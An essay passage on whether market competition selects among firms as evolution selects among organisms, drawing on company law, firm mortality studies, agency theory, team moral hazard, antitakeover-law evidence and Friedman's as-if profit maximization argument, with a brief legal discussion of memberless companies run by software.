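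The comparison with stars therefore leaves out how a growing bakery takes customers from its rivals, hires some of their staff and trains them in its own routines. A long-lived star does not make other stars more like itself. Another reader objected that corporations copy each other's successful ideas without anything resembling biological reproduction. A third replied that very few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control, which W. Edwards Deming and others had been promoting since the 1930s. They disagree about how fast firms imitate each other, which could be measured, but nobody in the exchange produced a survey.

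Growth and persistence alone can't produce cumulative adaptation, in which many small changes build up into a complicated arrangement, each spreading because it helps and then serving as the base for the next. Like subset selection, they only select among existing ways of working. They can't create a chain with a central kitchen, timed deliveries and a franchise contract, whose parts are useful mostly in combination.

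A long-lived firm may well accumulate improvements, as when a carmaker refines its production line every year for thirty years. But its engineers choose the refinements, and its manuals and training preserve them. The market only lets this firm grow at the expense of one with worse engineers. So I think Yudkowsky is right that complex features of firms come mainly from human design.

His argument is much weaker against differences of degree, such as how much profit a firm reinvests or how readily it lays people off. Firms already differ in these ways, so nothing new has to evolve, and poor copying between firms matters little if each firm keeps its policy long enough for market shares to respond. Market shares will hardly respond if every new chief executive reverses the last one's policy.

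## How company law gives firms boundaries and life cycles

Even a firm that keeps its routines for decades makes a poor unit of selection if its fate depends on its owners' private affairs. Suppose two sisters own a well-run bakery and one loses a lot of money on a house. If her creditors can take the ovens, the bakery closes for a reason unrelated to how it makes or sells bread. Company law mostly prevents this by treating the company as a legal person that can own the ovens, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. In ecological scaffolding terms, these rules keep patches separate.

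### Entity shielding

A firm can deal with thousands of workers, suppliers and customers only if somebody has authority to sign for it and it owns assets that others can claim if it breaks its promises. In *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, Hansmann and Kraakman (2000) argue that the essential job of organizational law is to keep those assets separate from the owners' own. *Organizational Law as Commitment Device* (2017) describes their theory as dominant among business law scholars.

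In *Law and the Rise of the Firm*, Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire (2006) use the term "entity shielding" for rules that protect a firm's assets from its owners' personal creditors. An ordinary partnership has weak shielding. The firm's own creditors are paid first from its assets, but a partner's personal creditors may still be able to force it into liquidation. A business corporation has strong shielding, because personal creditors can seize a shareholder's shares but not the company's machinery. A charity has complete shielding, since the creditors of the people it helps have no claim on it.

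Hansmann and colleagues imagine a medieval Florentine merchant who is a partner in a local cloth maker, a trading firm in Bruges and a bank in Rome. Without shielding, the Bruges firm's creditors could claim his share of the cloth business on equal terms with its wool suppliers. A careful wool supplier would therefore have to investigate the businesses in Bruges and Rome before giving credit to the cloth maker. With even weak shielding, the supplier can concentrate on the cloth business, which he understands.

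Without shielding, competition would select among merchants, with all their affairs, more than among cloth businesses. An excellent cloth maker could close because a partner lost money on a cargo in Bruges, and a poor one could get cheap credit because its partners were rich. Cloth makers would still open and close, but their success would depend less on how they made cloth, so selection on their methods would be weaker.

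Partners could hardly arrange this protection by themselves. Each would have to persuade all his personal landlords and lenders to give up any claim on the business. Those lenders would charge him more, while all the partners shared the benefit, so each would be tempted not to get the waivers, and the others could seldom check. Hansmann and colleagues conclude that only a legal rule that binds outsiders without their agreement can provide this protection.

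Somebody also has to enforce the rule. Zhang and Morley argue that strangers cannot cooperate on the scale of a business corporation without a modern state to enforce their agreements. Late imperial China adopted a modern corporation statute, but use of the corporate form grew little at first.

### Limited liability

Limited liability, the reverse of entity shielding, protects the owners' personal property from the firm's creditors. It matters less for the firm's boundary than entity shielding does. California did without it from 1849 to 1931 and made shareholders cover unpaid corporate debts in proportion to their holdings. Firms can also get much of the same protection by contract. Many English companies did so before limited liability became their legal default, partly by putting a word such as "limited" in their names.

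If owners were fully liable for their firms' debts, a failing shipyard could ruin a shareholder who also owned half a bakery. Entity shielding would still stop the shipyard's creditors from seizing the bakery's assets, though she might have to sell her stake in the bakery. The larger effect would be on credit, because lenders would consider the owners' wealth as well as the firm's prospects. A firm with rich backers would then outlast an equally good firm without them. This happens to some extent even with limited liability, because lenders can ask owners for personal guarantees. Blair (2003), in *Locking in Capital*, reports that nineteenth-century creditors commonly did.

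Limited liability also affects which losses count in selection. A company with £1 million of assets that does £5 million of damage to its neighbours loses only £1 million, and the neighbours bear the rest unless insurance pays. The company could not have capped its losses this way by contract, because the neighbours never signed one. A dangerous method can therefore look more profitable in the company's accounts than it is for society as a whole.

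### Capital lock-in and perpetual existence

A firm can also end because one of its owners wants their money back. Suppose a partnership has five partners, and each has a 3 per cent chance each year of dying or leaving. If the first departure breaks up the firm, it has only about a 22 per cent chance of lasting ten years, however good its methods are. Blair argues that nineteenth-century American businesses adopted the corporate form chiefly to avoid this, because shareholders could not withdraw capital without the approval of a board of directors, a restriction she calls lock-in.

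Her main example is the sewing-machine firm of Isaac Singer and his partner Edward Clark. In 1860 the public learned that Singer had families with several women. Clark foresaw that when Singer died, the heirs' claims could force the partnership to sell much of the business. The firm earned more cash than it could reinvest and had little or no debt, so it needed neither new investors nor limited liability. It became a corporation in 1863, and when Singer died in 1875, his heirs could inherit shares without breaking up the factories or the sales network.

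Blair calls her evidence largely anecdotal, and she gives counterexamples. Andrew Carnegie's steel partners signed an agreement that let the survivors buy out a dead partner at book value over a long period. The agreement worked until the late 1890s, when a feud with Henry Frick led to a court case and then to incorporation. The Baldwin Locomotive Works operated as an individual business or a partnership from 1831 to 1909. It paid out dead partners' shares slowly and chose new partners from its own like-minded staff.

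Hansmann and colleagues also point out that partners have long been able to promise one another not to withdraw, but that such a promise does not bind a partner's personal creditors. They therefore think the law is indispensable for shielding the firm from those creditors. Both protections matter for selection because they prevent firms from dying for reasons unrelated to their methods. Carnegie and Baldwin show that a partnership can do much of this for itself, but it then depends on who the partners are and whether they stay on good terms.

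Perpetual existence means that a company's legal life has no fixed end and continues when its members die. *Corporate Personhood and Limited Sovereignty* (Pollman, 2021) lists it with lock-in among the features that made the corporate form popular. Without it, each generation of owners would have to found a new firm and transfer the property and contracts to it. These transfers would interrupt growth, because the firm in the earlier example needed about 48 years to go from 1 per cent of its market to half, which is longer than most owners run a business. Baldwin's partnerships did hand the business on, so a business can survive the interruption.

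### Births, deaths and what happens between

Incorporation is the closest legal event to a firm's birth. Blair cites surveys that counted 335 charters for American business corporations by 1800 and nearly 500,000 business corporations by 1890. But incorporation only sets the firm's legal boundary, and this can happen long before or after the firm develops its way of working. A new company may have no staff, customers or routines, while a bakery that incorporates after twenty years of trading is already a mature firm.

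In liquidation, the closest equivalent to death for a company, a liquidator sells its assets, pays creditors in order of priority and closes it down. In a reorganization, creditors accept less than they are owed or exchange their claims for shares, and the company continues. Reorganization can preserve good routines in a firm that borrowed too much, but it can also preserve bad ones. Rescue with public money raises further problems because the cost falls on people who never chose to lend.

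In a merger, two companies become one, and their routines may combine, remain separate or disappear. A company can also divide by placing one of its businesses in a new company and giving its own shareholders the new shares. This can move a whole department, with its staff and machines, into the new firm. It is therefore closer to cell division than the spin-offs founded by employees who left carmakers, and it probably preserves more of the old routines.

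### How long companies last

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied more than 25,000 companies traded on North American stock markets from 1950 to 2009. They counted a company as born when its sales first appeared in a financial database and as dead when they stopped appearing. Their main estimates give a half-life of ten to twelve years, and a company's chance of disappearing in a given year was roughly the same at any age. With a half-life of ten years, about 7% of the remaining companies disappear each year, and a quarter of the original group is left after twenty years.

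A constant death rate means that a company does not become safer by surviving. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that markets gradually select the fittest companies. Suppose half of all companies have a fixed 4 per cent yearly risk of death and the other half a fixed 12 per cent. The combined death rate starts at 8 per cent but falls to about 5 per cent after twenty years, because most of the fragile companies have gone. A constant rate suggests that differences in risk are small or do not last, or that ageing offsets the effect of losing the fragile companies.

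The death rate of companies is only approximately constant. One of the curves that Daepp and colleagues fitted levels off with about 7.5 per cent of companies still alive. Taken literally, that curve implies a death rate that falls from nearly 7 per cent a year at first to about 4 per cent after thirty years, which would be consistent with a minority of companies being more durable. They also calculate that a constant death rate of 10 per cent a year would leave none of 100 million companies alive after 200 years, although some companies are older than that.

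Most of these deaths were not recorded as failures either. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1 per cent of them, bankruptcy for 4.5 per cent and liquidation for 3.5 per cent. The database lists the reason for a further 28 per cent only as "other". Some buyers want a struggling firm's customers and others want a successful firm's methods, so a merger can be a sign of low or high fitness. The half-life therefore measures how long a listed company keeps its separate identity, and cannot by itself show how strongly markets remove bad firms.

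Richmond and Roehner (2022), in *On the Mortality of Companies*, found by contrast that death rates first fall with age and later rise. In their data on American start-ups from 1947 to 1954, the yearly rate was roughly 24 per cent at age two and 5 per cent at age ten. This need not contradict Daepp and colleagues, whose companies had usually passed through their riskiest years before joining a stock market. The early fall would be expected if weak firms die first, but young firms also learn and grow, which would lower the rate even without selection.

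The later rise is much less certain. It comes from 53 companies that were in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, in 1984 but not in 2021. An eighteenth-century brewery could enter this sample only by surviving until 1984, so the sample leaves out companies founded long ago that died young. It also leaves out companies that were still in the index in 2021. Both omissions make death look rarer at young ages and more common at old ages than it was.

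### Which unit does the market select?

Legal boundaries do not always match the businesses that succeed or fail in the market. Hansmann and Kraakman describe an enterprise that owns both hotels and oil fields. If it is a single company, a disaster in the oil business can leave the hotels' linen supplier unpaid. If a parent company owns a separate subsidiary for each business, the oil subsidiary can go bankrupt while the hotels keep operating.

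If a group puts its hotels and its oil business in separate subsidiaries, one can go bankrupt while the other survives, but the parent's board still decides where profits go. It can spend the hotels' earnings on new oil wells or, within legal limits, take money out of a subsidiary that is about to fail. Failure therefore happens to individual subsidiaries, while growth happens at the level of the group. If the group keeps both businesses in one company, the hotels' profits can carry the oil business through a bad year, and the market selects mainly on their combined results.

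A franchised restaurant typically belongs to a local company that pays to use a brand and follow its manual. If the local owner hires badly, that company may go bankrupt, and another owner can reopen the site with the same brand and menu. Failures among local companies therefore select among the practices the manual leaves to them, such as hiring. Whether the manual spreads depends on how many outlets the whole brand gains or loses, and a single bankruptcy may have little effect on that.

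A plant sold intact after a bankruptcy can outlast the company that built it. Suppose a paper mill has lower costs than its rivals, but its owner borrowed so much that the interest exceeds the mill's profits. The owner goes into liquidation, and a competitor buys the mill, keeps the crew and runs it as before. The market has selected against the borrowing, while the mill's routines have survived under a new owner. If the competitor instead dismisses the crew and moves the machines elsewhere, the routines are lost.

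A takeover can also end one legal person or create another while the business continues. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese company founded in 578, went into liquidation in 2006, when Takamatsu Corporation bought its assets. A company register would treat this as the firm's death, but whether its craft survived depends on whether the buyer kept the people who practised it. Du Pont, the American explosives maker, became a Delaware corporation in 1899. Three cousins bought out their elders and reincorporated the business in New Jersey in 1903. Anyone who counted only legal persons would see a new company replacing an old one, although the same family still ran the business.

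To find out whether an efficient method is spreading, an economist has to follow the plants, brands or teams that use it as well as the companies. Company records are more useful for studying traits of the whole legal unit, such as how much it borrows.

### Companies run by software

A company can have these boundaries without a human manager. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, the American law professor Bayern (2014) proposed using a limited liability company, or LLC, to hold an autonomous computer system's money and contracts. An LLC is an American type of company that is owned by its "members" and run largely according to a contract called the operating agreement. In Bayern's scheme, a person sets up an LLC, writes an agreement that puts software in charge, and then withdraws, leaving the company with no members. Bayern (2021) argued in *In the Company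 of Robots* that this works under existing law whether or not the software is intelligent.

If software controlled an LLC, the LLC would be the legal person. Häusermann's *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems* summarizes the claim that certain American states allow this arrangement, and considers it from the standpoint of Swiss law. An ordinary corporation is harder to use this way. Delaware, for example, requires each director to be a natural person.

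*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) rejects three reasons critics give for expecting courts to block companies with no members: the reading of the statutes is too strange, judges fear robots taking over, and law exists to promote human rights. On an Oxford law blog, Bayern (2019) compared a company with no members to one with thousands who are powerless because their agreement requires them to act unanimously. The comparison shows how little human control the law may require, but a judge could accept it and still prefer a formal rule that a company must have at least one member. Since American states generally let a company's home state govern its internal affairs, Bayern expects that a memberless company formed where the law permits it could probably operate elsewhere too.

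In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki responds to Bayern's argument by warning that algorithms can lawfully control most types of company in most countries, and that governments, particularly in the United States, cannot tell who controls the companies they charter. Companies can also move easily to another jurisdiction, and governments compete to attract them, so LoPucki considers effective regulation virtually impossible. He expects companies controlled by algorithms to prosper first in crime and terrorism, where he thinks they have the greatest advantage over companies controlled by people.

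LoPucki (2018), in a newspaper article also called *Algorithmic entities*, wrote that legal scholars agreed putting an algorithm in control of a corporation breaks no law. Bayern was still answering objections a year later, which suggests that LoPucki overstated the agreement. The claim that regulation is virtually impossible also seems overstated, because a bank or tax office can require any company, wherever it was chartered, to name a responsible person. Boing Boing's *What happens if you give an AI control over a corporation?* (2018) objects that corporations under human control already behave much as LoPucki fears. If so, software control might add less new danger than he supposes, though that wouldn't make it safe.

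A state could declare that AI systems cannot be legal persons, but this alone might not affect Bayern's scheme, in which the LLC owns the property and signs the contracts. To prevent the scheme, the state would probably also have to require a human member or manager with real power to intervene. Even then, the company could have a human owner and leave all its decisions to software.

Arbel and colleagues (2026) propose the "A-corp", a legal form for companies that humans own and AI systems run. This would let courts connect the AI's actions to a human owner. Owners also affect market selection because they can take out profits, sell the company or wind it up. A memberless LLC has no owner to do this, so unless its operating agreement provides otherwise, it could reinvest everything it earned and continue until it ran out of money or a court dissolved it.

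## When employees' interests work against the firm's

The people inside a firm can want different things even when its legal boundaries are secure. A bakery's manager may hire her cousin over a better baker, and the head of deliveries may ask for a third van because a bigger fleet brings a bigger salary. Both decisions hurt the bakery. If people who act this way also rise fastest, their habits can spread through the bakery while it loses customers to its rivals. Similarly, fast-dividing cells can take over a patch of cells that founds few new patches.

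### Agency costs

Economists usually analyse this problem with a theory from Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976). Jensen and Meckling define an agency relationship as a contract in which one person, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service that involves making decisions. If both look after their own interests, the agent will sometimes make decisions the principal would not want. Agency costs are the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring the agent, what the agent spends on guarantees of good conduct (an outside audit, for instance), and the "residual loss" from decisions that still go against the principal's interest.

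A manager who owns all of a firm's shares bears the full cost of thicker office carpets, so she buys them only if they are worth at least a dollar to her for each dollar spent. Once she has sold 5 per cent of the shares, each dollar the firm spends costs her 95 cents, and she will approve carpets that are worth 96 cents to her. If she owns only 5 per cent, they need to be worth just over 5 cents. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) cites a representative sample of large American public firms in which 90 per cent of chief executives owned less than 5 per cent of their company.

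Jensen and Meckling thought the main loss probably came from managers neglecting new opportunities rather than from such perks. As a manager's stake falls, she has less reason to look for profitable ventures or learn about new technologies, because doing so takes effort and causes worry. This neglect is harder for an auditor to detect than spending on perks.

An owner who sells shares in her firm bears the cost of the extra perks she then takes, provided that buyers expect her to take them. Suppose a bakery is worth £1,000,000 while its founder owns all of it, and buyers expect this to drop to £900,000 once she owns half. They will pay £450,000 for the other half, so she ends up £100,000 poorer, less whatever the extra perks are worth to her. Now suppose that spending £20,000 on audits and spending limits would cut the loss from perks to £40,000. The bakery would then be worth £940,000, and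 the founder would agree to these controls if she valued the perks she gave up at less than £40,000.

She could borrow instead of selling shares, but then her interests would conflict with the lenders'. Jensen and Meckling point out that nobody would lend $100 million to a firm whose owner had put in $10,000. Such an owner would have good reason to gamble with the money, since she would keep most of the winnings and the lenders would bear most of the losses.

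In their view, competition does not remove agency costs either. A firm that wastes 5 per cent of its income this way can survive if its rivals waste as much or more. In the share equation, too, waste common to every firm does not affect market shares.

### Shirking in teams

Agency costs arise at every level of a firm, and they are hard to control when people produce something together. If four people carry a piano upstairs, nobody can tell from the result how hard each one lifted. In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz described the classical firm as a team doing this kind of joint work. One central person has a contract with each member, can renegotiate any contract without consulting the others, and keeps whatever is left after paying everyone, so careless supervision costs that person money. Jensen and Meckling agreed that monitoring matters but thought that joint production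 explained only a small part of how people in firms behave.

If a team can observe only its total output and pays all of it out to its members, no rule for sharing that output lets the team do without a supervisor. Holmstrom (1982) analysed this problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, and Border (2004) fills in the details of the proof in notes also called *Moral hazard in teams*.

1. At the efficient level of effort, a worker's last hour adds as much to output as it costs the worker in tiredness and lost leisure. Say this is £20 for each of ten workers.
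2. To stop a worker from skipping that hour, the rule must cut the pay of anyone who skips it by at least £20.
3. The team sees that output is £20 lower but not who caused it, so the rule has to cut everyone's pay by £20, or £200 in total.
4. The team has only £20 less to share out. The rule would have to withhold £180 that the team has earned, which contradicts the assumption that it pays out everything.

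If the ten workers share equally, each loses only £2 by skipping an hour that would produce £20, so they all work much less than is efficient. Border's proof also covers every other sharing rule, including those in which pay jumps at certain levels of output.

The remedy is to let someone outside the team keep some of the money. Suppose efficient effort by ten workers produces £2,000 and costs each of them £100. Each worker is paid £150 if output reaches £2,000 and nothing if it falls short. Someone who shirks then loses £150 to save at most £100, so nobody shirks if the others are working. The outsider keeps the remaining £500 when the team meets the target and all the output when it doesn't. Holmstrom therefore argues that firms that partly separate ownership from labour have an advantage over partnerships that share all their output. An outside owner can solve this incentive problem, but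 also creates the one that Jensen and Meckling described.

The remedy has its own weaknesses. If each worker expects the others to slack, nobody has a reason to work. An owner who keeps all £1,999 when output falls £1 short also has an incentive to cause a small shortfall on the last day. Rasmusen's *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (1987) shows that the scheme doesn't generally produce efficient effort when workers dislike risk, as most people do. Among rules that pay out all the output, a "massacre" contract works in the widest range of cases. It punishes everyone except one member when output is low, so few people would probably sign one.

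### Selection inside the firm

Agency theory uses employees' own goals to explain why they act against the firm's interests. Selection inside a firm can produce the same behavior even if everyone means well. Suppose some department heads sincerely believe that their departments need more money, while others hand back what they do not need. If the firm promotes people who have run large budgets, after ten years most of its senior managers will be people who ask for more.

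To compare this process with competition between firms, call employees contributors if they put their effort into the firm's results, and self-servers if they put it into their own advancement. Influence means a say over budgets, hiring and how the work is done. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, writes the Price equation for two levels at once, which in slightly changed notation is:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov(w, z)]

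Here z is 1 for a contributor and 0 for a self-server, so a firm's average, Z, is its share of contributors. W is the factor by which a firm's total influence grows, w is the same factor for one employee, and w̄ is the average of w over all employees. The first term on the right measures selection between firms, and is positive if firms with a larger share of contributors grow faster. The second measures average selection within firms, and is negative if self-servers gain influence at contributors' expense.

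Two firms have 100 employees each, with 80 contributors in the first and 20 in the second. Everyone starts with equal influence. Each firm grows by 20 per cent times its share of contributors, so the first grows by 16 per cent and the second by 4 per cent. The table shows how contributors' share of influence after one round depends on how much more influence a self-server ends up with than a contributor in the same firm.

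| | First firm | Second firm | Both firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Self-servers gain no extra influence | 80% | 20% | 51.6% |
| Self-servers gain 10% more | 78.4% | 18.5% | 50.1% |
| Self-servers gain 20% more | 76.9% | 17.2% | 48.7% |

When self-servers gain 10 per cent more, contributors' share falls within each firm but still rises slightly overall, because the firm with more contributors has grown. Dividing by w̄, which is 1.10, the between-firm term adds 1.64 percentage points and the within-firm term removes 1.53. When self-servers gain 20 per cent more, the between-firm term is the same, but the within-firm term removes 2.93 points. The two terms cancel out when self-servers gain a little under 11 per cent more.

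An employee's prospects depend on their firm as well as their own behaviour. In the 10 per cent case, a contributor in the first firm gains about 14 per cent in influence, while a self-server in the second gains about 6 per cent. The between-firm term also depends on the firms having different shares of contributors. If both had started with 50 contributors, they would have grown equally, and contributors' overall share would have dropped to 47.6 per cent.

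The contributors' gain in the 10 per cent case does not last. If the same rules continue, their overall share peaks at 50.2 per cent in the third round, falls below half in the sixth and is about 47 per cent after the tenth. This happens because self-servers are gaining inside both firms and nothing replaces the lost contributors. In the model of cells in patches, each new patch starts from a single cell, which repeatedly undoes such damage, but few firms start that way.

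The analogy with cells is limited because a cell that divides faster leaves more cells like itself, while promoting a self-serving employee gives her more influence without creating more employees like her. Her behaviour spreads only if she hires people like herself or junior staff imitate her, and junior staff may dislike her methods enough to do the opposite. The figures above therefore measure who has power in the two firms, and most employees may behave differently from those people.

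People can also change their behaviour, so a salesman who chases his own commission may start helping colleagues as soon as the firm changes the commission scheme. The two-level equation, as written here, assumes that each person's behaviour stays the same, and needs an extra term if that behaviour changes. Harré adds different terms, for AI agents that work alongside people and may come into conflict with them. A board can also rewrite its promotion rules, whereas cells cannot change the conditions that favour the fast-dividing ones.

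### What keeps self-serving in check

In the example, a firm that wants to protect its contributors has to reduce the extra influence that self-servers gain. Monitoring, such as audits, spending limits and supervision by people who know the work, does this by exposing self-servers. But monitoring costs money that the firm could have spent on growth, and past a certain point another pound spent on it saves less than a pound. Some self-serving is therefore worth tolerating, and firms whose work is easy to inspect should have less of it.

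Profit sharing reduces what employees gain by putting their own interests ahead of the firm's. As Holmstrom's argument implies, it works best in small groups, where each person's share is larger. Two partners who split the profit equally each gain 50p from an extra pound, whereas an employee who shares it equally with 99 others gains 1p. Large firms tend to give substantial shareholdings only to senior managers, whose decisions affect the whole firm's profit.

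Promotion rules directly determine which behaviour gains influence. If a supermarket chain promotes store managers on this quarter's sales, those who sell below cost will be promoted. Comparing managers can help, because if bad weather reduces sales at every store, the comparison shows that no single manager is to blame. Holmstrom finds that comparison is useful only for this kind of information, and that rivalry among employees has no value in itself. Rivalry can also do harm, since a manager can win a comparison by making colleagues look worse.

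Top managers have nobody above them to promote them, but they can be replaced. Jensen and Meckling expected them to stray furthest from the owners' interests when they are expensive to replace, for example because the job requires knowledge specific to the firm or because their performance is hard to judge. Owners can also sell their shares. If a company earns less than it could, its shares should be worth more to someone who would run it better, and that person can buy control and dismiss the managers. Fear of a hostile takeover, one that the company's managers oppose, may keep them careful even if nobody ever makes a bid.

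### Evidence from antitakeover laws

Managers' fear of takeovers is difficult to study by comparing well-governed firms with badly governed ones, because the two groups probably differ in many other ways. Bertrand and Mullainathan instead used a change that most firms did not choose, the business combination laws that 30 American states passed between 1985 and 1991. Under these laws, a buyer whose stake passes a certain threshold must wait three to five years to merge with the company or sell its assets, unless the board agreed before the buyer crossed the threshold. Buyers in the 1980s often borrowed heavily and repaid the loans by selling parts of the company, so the laws gave managers something close to a veto.

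A business combination law covers companies incorporated in the state that passed it, wherever their factories are. Roughly three-quarters of the companies in Bertrand and Mullainathan's sample had plants in more than one state. They could compare, for example, two plants in New York, one owned by a Delaware company and the other by a California company, before and after Delaware passed its law in 1988. Both plants faced the same local economy, but only the Delaware company's managers gained protection from takeovers.

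At the plants of protected companies, production workers' wages rose by about 1 per cent and white-collar wages by about 4 per cent. The companies closed fewer old plants but opened fewer new ones, and their overall size did not change significantly. Total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs combined) fell, and return on capital fell by nearly 1 per cent. *Is There Discretion in Wage Setting?*, an earlier study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, used data on whole firms and found that annual wages rose by 1 to 2 per cent, or about $500 per worker.

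Bertrand and Mullainathan found that managers free from shareholders' control seemed to want a quiet life, rather than to build empires as several older theories had predicted. They avoided the trouble of closing or opening plants, and may have paid higher wages to keep the peace with their staff. If such managers are typical, the self-serving behaviour that spreads in a poorly supervised firm may have more to do with avoiding difficult decisions than with grabbing resources.

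The main worry about such a study is that states may have passed the laws because their economies were changing. Bertrand and Mullainathan reply that single companies often lobbied for them, and that executives of the bus company Greyhound, for example, all but wrote Arizona's. A more serious problem is that companies could adopt defences of their own, such as the poison pill, which typically lets other shareholders buy new shares cheaply once a bidder's stake passes a threshold. A state law would have added little protection for a company that already had a strong defence, which makes it harder to believe that the laws caused the changes in wages and productivity. Studies of share prices don't settle the matter, since many found that prices fell when states passed antitakeover laws, while others found no significant effect.

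### Does competition do the same job?

Giroud and Mueller (2010) used the same 30 laws in *Does corporate governance matter in competitive industries?* to test whether competition for customers disciplines managers when the threat of takeover weakens. They sorted industries by the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares. The index is 0.01 for an industry of a hundred equal firms and 0.38 for one with three firms holding 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the market. After the laws passed, operating performance dropped significantly in uncompetitive industries, with a drop of 1.5 percentage points in the most concentrated fifth of the sample. In highly competitive industries, the effect was close to zero and not statistically significant.

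The details fit the quiet-life explanation. According to Giroud and Mueller's working paper of the same title (2009), wages, overheads and input costs rose after the laws, but only in uncompetitive industries. Share prices also fell significantly when newspapers first reported the laws, but again only in those industries. In *Corporate Governance, Product Market Competition, and Equity Prices* (2011), Giroud and Mueller likewise found that weakly governed firms had lower share returns and worse operating performance only in uncompetitive industries. The 2011 result is less secure, because weakly governed firms may differ from others in ways unrelated to governance.

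These results and Jensen and Meckling's claim that competition does not eliminate agency costs can both be true. The laws protected companies according to where they were incorporated, so a protected firm in a competitive industry could still face rivals whose managers feared a takeover. If it became slacker than those rivals, it would lose customers. The tests cannot detect waste that every firm in an industry shares, which is the kind Jensen and Meckling said could survive.

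The tests also do not show that the market removed badly run firms. Managers in competitive industries may have stayed careful because they could see the danger of failing. In the Price equation, that effect would fall under transmission.

In theory, more competition can also weaken managers' incentives. Klaus Schmidt's *Managerial Incentives and Product Market Competition* (1997) describes two effects of competition. It makes bankruptcy more likely, so a manager who wants to keep her job works harder to cut costs. But it also reduces the firm's profits, which can make her extra effort worth less to the owners than the bonus needed to get it. Suppose a better production method would save 10p a unit for a year before becoming obsolete, and the manager would need a £70,000 bonus to introduce it. A firm that sells a million units a year would save £100,000, which is more than the bonus. If new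 rivals took half its customers, it would save only £50,000, and the owners would do better to keep the old method.

The second effect can disappear if customers switch easily, because a cheaper product then wins sales from rivals and the saving applies to more units. Giroud and Mueller's results suggest that pressure on managers was stronger in competitive industries, but they do not test Schmidt's theory directly. Giroud and Mueller compared how firms in different industries reacted to weaker takeover threats, whereas a direct test would require following the same firms as competition increased.

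## Whether surviving firms behave as if they maximized profit

Jensen and Meckling's point that waste can survive if rivals waste just as much is awkward for standard economic theory, which usually assumes that firms maximize profit. Many economists accept that managers often don't do this. They defend the assumption by arguing that competition removes the firms that fall short, so the survivors behave as if they maximized profit, whatever their managers intend. Milton Friedman gave the best-known statement of this claim, called as-if maximization, in a 1953 essay on method.

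### Friedman's argument

Friedman held that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by whether its assumptions are realistic. An expert billiard player takes his shots as if he had worked out the angles with formulas, though he may say that he just figures it out. The leaves on a tree are arranged as if each one sought the most sunlight, because leaves grow better where there is more sun. Friedman's argument about firms has the same form:

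1. Something determines how each firm behaves, whether habit, chance or anything else.
2. If this leads the firm to do what a well-informed maximizer of expected returns would do, the firm prospers and gains resources with which to expand.
3. If it doesn't, the firm tends to lose resources, and can continue only with money from outside.
4. Firms that stay in business therefore behave roughly like maximizers, and "maximize returns" is a fair summary of what it takes to survive.

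He thought the assumption's record of successful predictions was even better evidence than selection, though he admitted it was hard to document.

The third step is the weakest. A firm loses resources when it loses money, not when it earns less than it could. A bakery that earns £50,000 when it could have earned £80,000 is still adding to its resources. Alchian therefore claimed only that survivors need positive profits. In 1951 the economist Stephen Enke tried to extend the argument to profit maximization (Blume and Easley 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). He argued that when firms compete actively, only those at or near their best possible position will earn the normal profit they need to survive. In the three-firm example, low-cost Firm C does push Firm A into losses. But Enke's argument requires a firm like C to exist, and A's losses don't create one.

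### Penrose's and Winter's objections

Edith Penrose attacked the biological version of the argument, including Alchian's, in 1952. She accepted analogies that only make an explanation livelier, but thought that an analogy meant to explain something needs the two cases to have enough in common, and that firms and organisms did not. She argued that the biological account leaves out the conscious wish to make money, which explains much of what firms do. She added that innovation is easy to understand as people's attempt to do something, but is left unexplained if it is treated as chance mutation.

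Penrose also feared that the analogy gave the growth of firms an "aura of 'naturalness'" and drew attention away from ethics and public policy. She quoted John D. Rockefeller, who had called the growth of a large business "merely a survival of the fittest". In *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, Levallois thinks later commentators have ignored this political worry.

Her point about motives doesn't refute the selection argument, because a market can still select among firms whose founders all acted deliberately. It does make selection less necessary, since firms whose owners want money and watch their rivals closely may come close to maximizing profit without any of them closing. Her political worry is a fair warning about how people use the argument. Legislators choose the bankruptcy and tax rules under which firms survive, so survival isn't evidence that a firm deserves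 to survive.

Sidney Winter began publishing a different kind of objection in 1964. He accepted that markets select firms, and examined the conditions under which selection would produce profit maximizers.

The selection argument requires firms to have stable habits, among other things. Friedman allowed that chance might determine what a firm does, but firms that choose at random every year do not meet Lewontin's heredity condition, so the growth of the lucky ones would not improve their industry's choices.

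Selection can also favor a maximizer only if one exists, as Blume and Easley note, and there may be none if firms stop looking for better methods once they are doing well enough, which economists call satisficing. Ten bakeries might each make a loaf for £1 and sell it for £1.05, while an untried method would cost 80p. If the owners are content with 5p a loaf, nobody searches and nobody loses money, so all ten can survive indefinitely with costs 20p above the lowest possible. If one bakery keeps experimenting anyway, finds the method and sells at 95p, the others lose 5p a loaf and have to search, copy or close. The title of Winter's 1971 paper refers to firms that keep searching as an "innovating remnant".

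Nelson and Winter built a model in which surviving firms do behave as if they maximized profit. Prices were fixed, every firm had access to the same technology, and firms grew out of retained earnings. Maximizers' earnings grew fastest, so they took over the market. But Nelson and Winter warned that the ranking of decision rules by profit may change with market conditions, so no rule need be best throughout. Winter's *Competition and Selection* (1987) described the selection argument as mostly an "informal auxiliary defence, or crutch" for standard theory.

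### Beating rivals or maximizing profit

When a few firms share a market, each firm's output affects what the others earn. A firm that gives up some profit lowers its own chance of survival, but it may lower the chances of its profit-maximizing competitors even more. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, calls this "spiteful" behaviour.

Take two firms with no costs, in a market where the price in pounds is 12 minus their total output.

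| Firm 1 makes | Firm 2 makes | Price | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | £6 | £18 | £18 |
| 4 | 4 | £4 | £16 | £16 |
| 5 | 4 | £3 | £15 | £12 |
| 5 | 5 | £2 | £10 | £10 |
| 6 | 5 | £1 | £6 | £5 |
| 6 | 6 | £0 | £0 | £0 |

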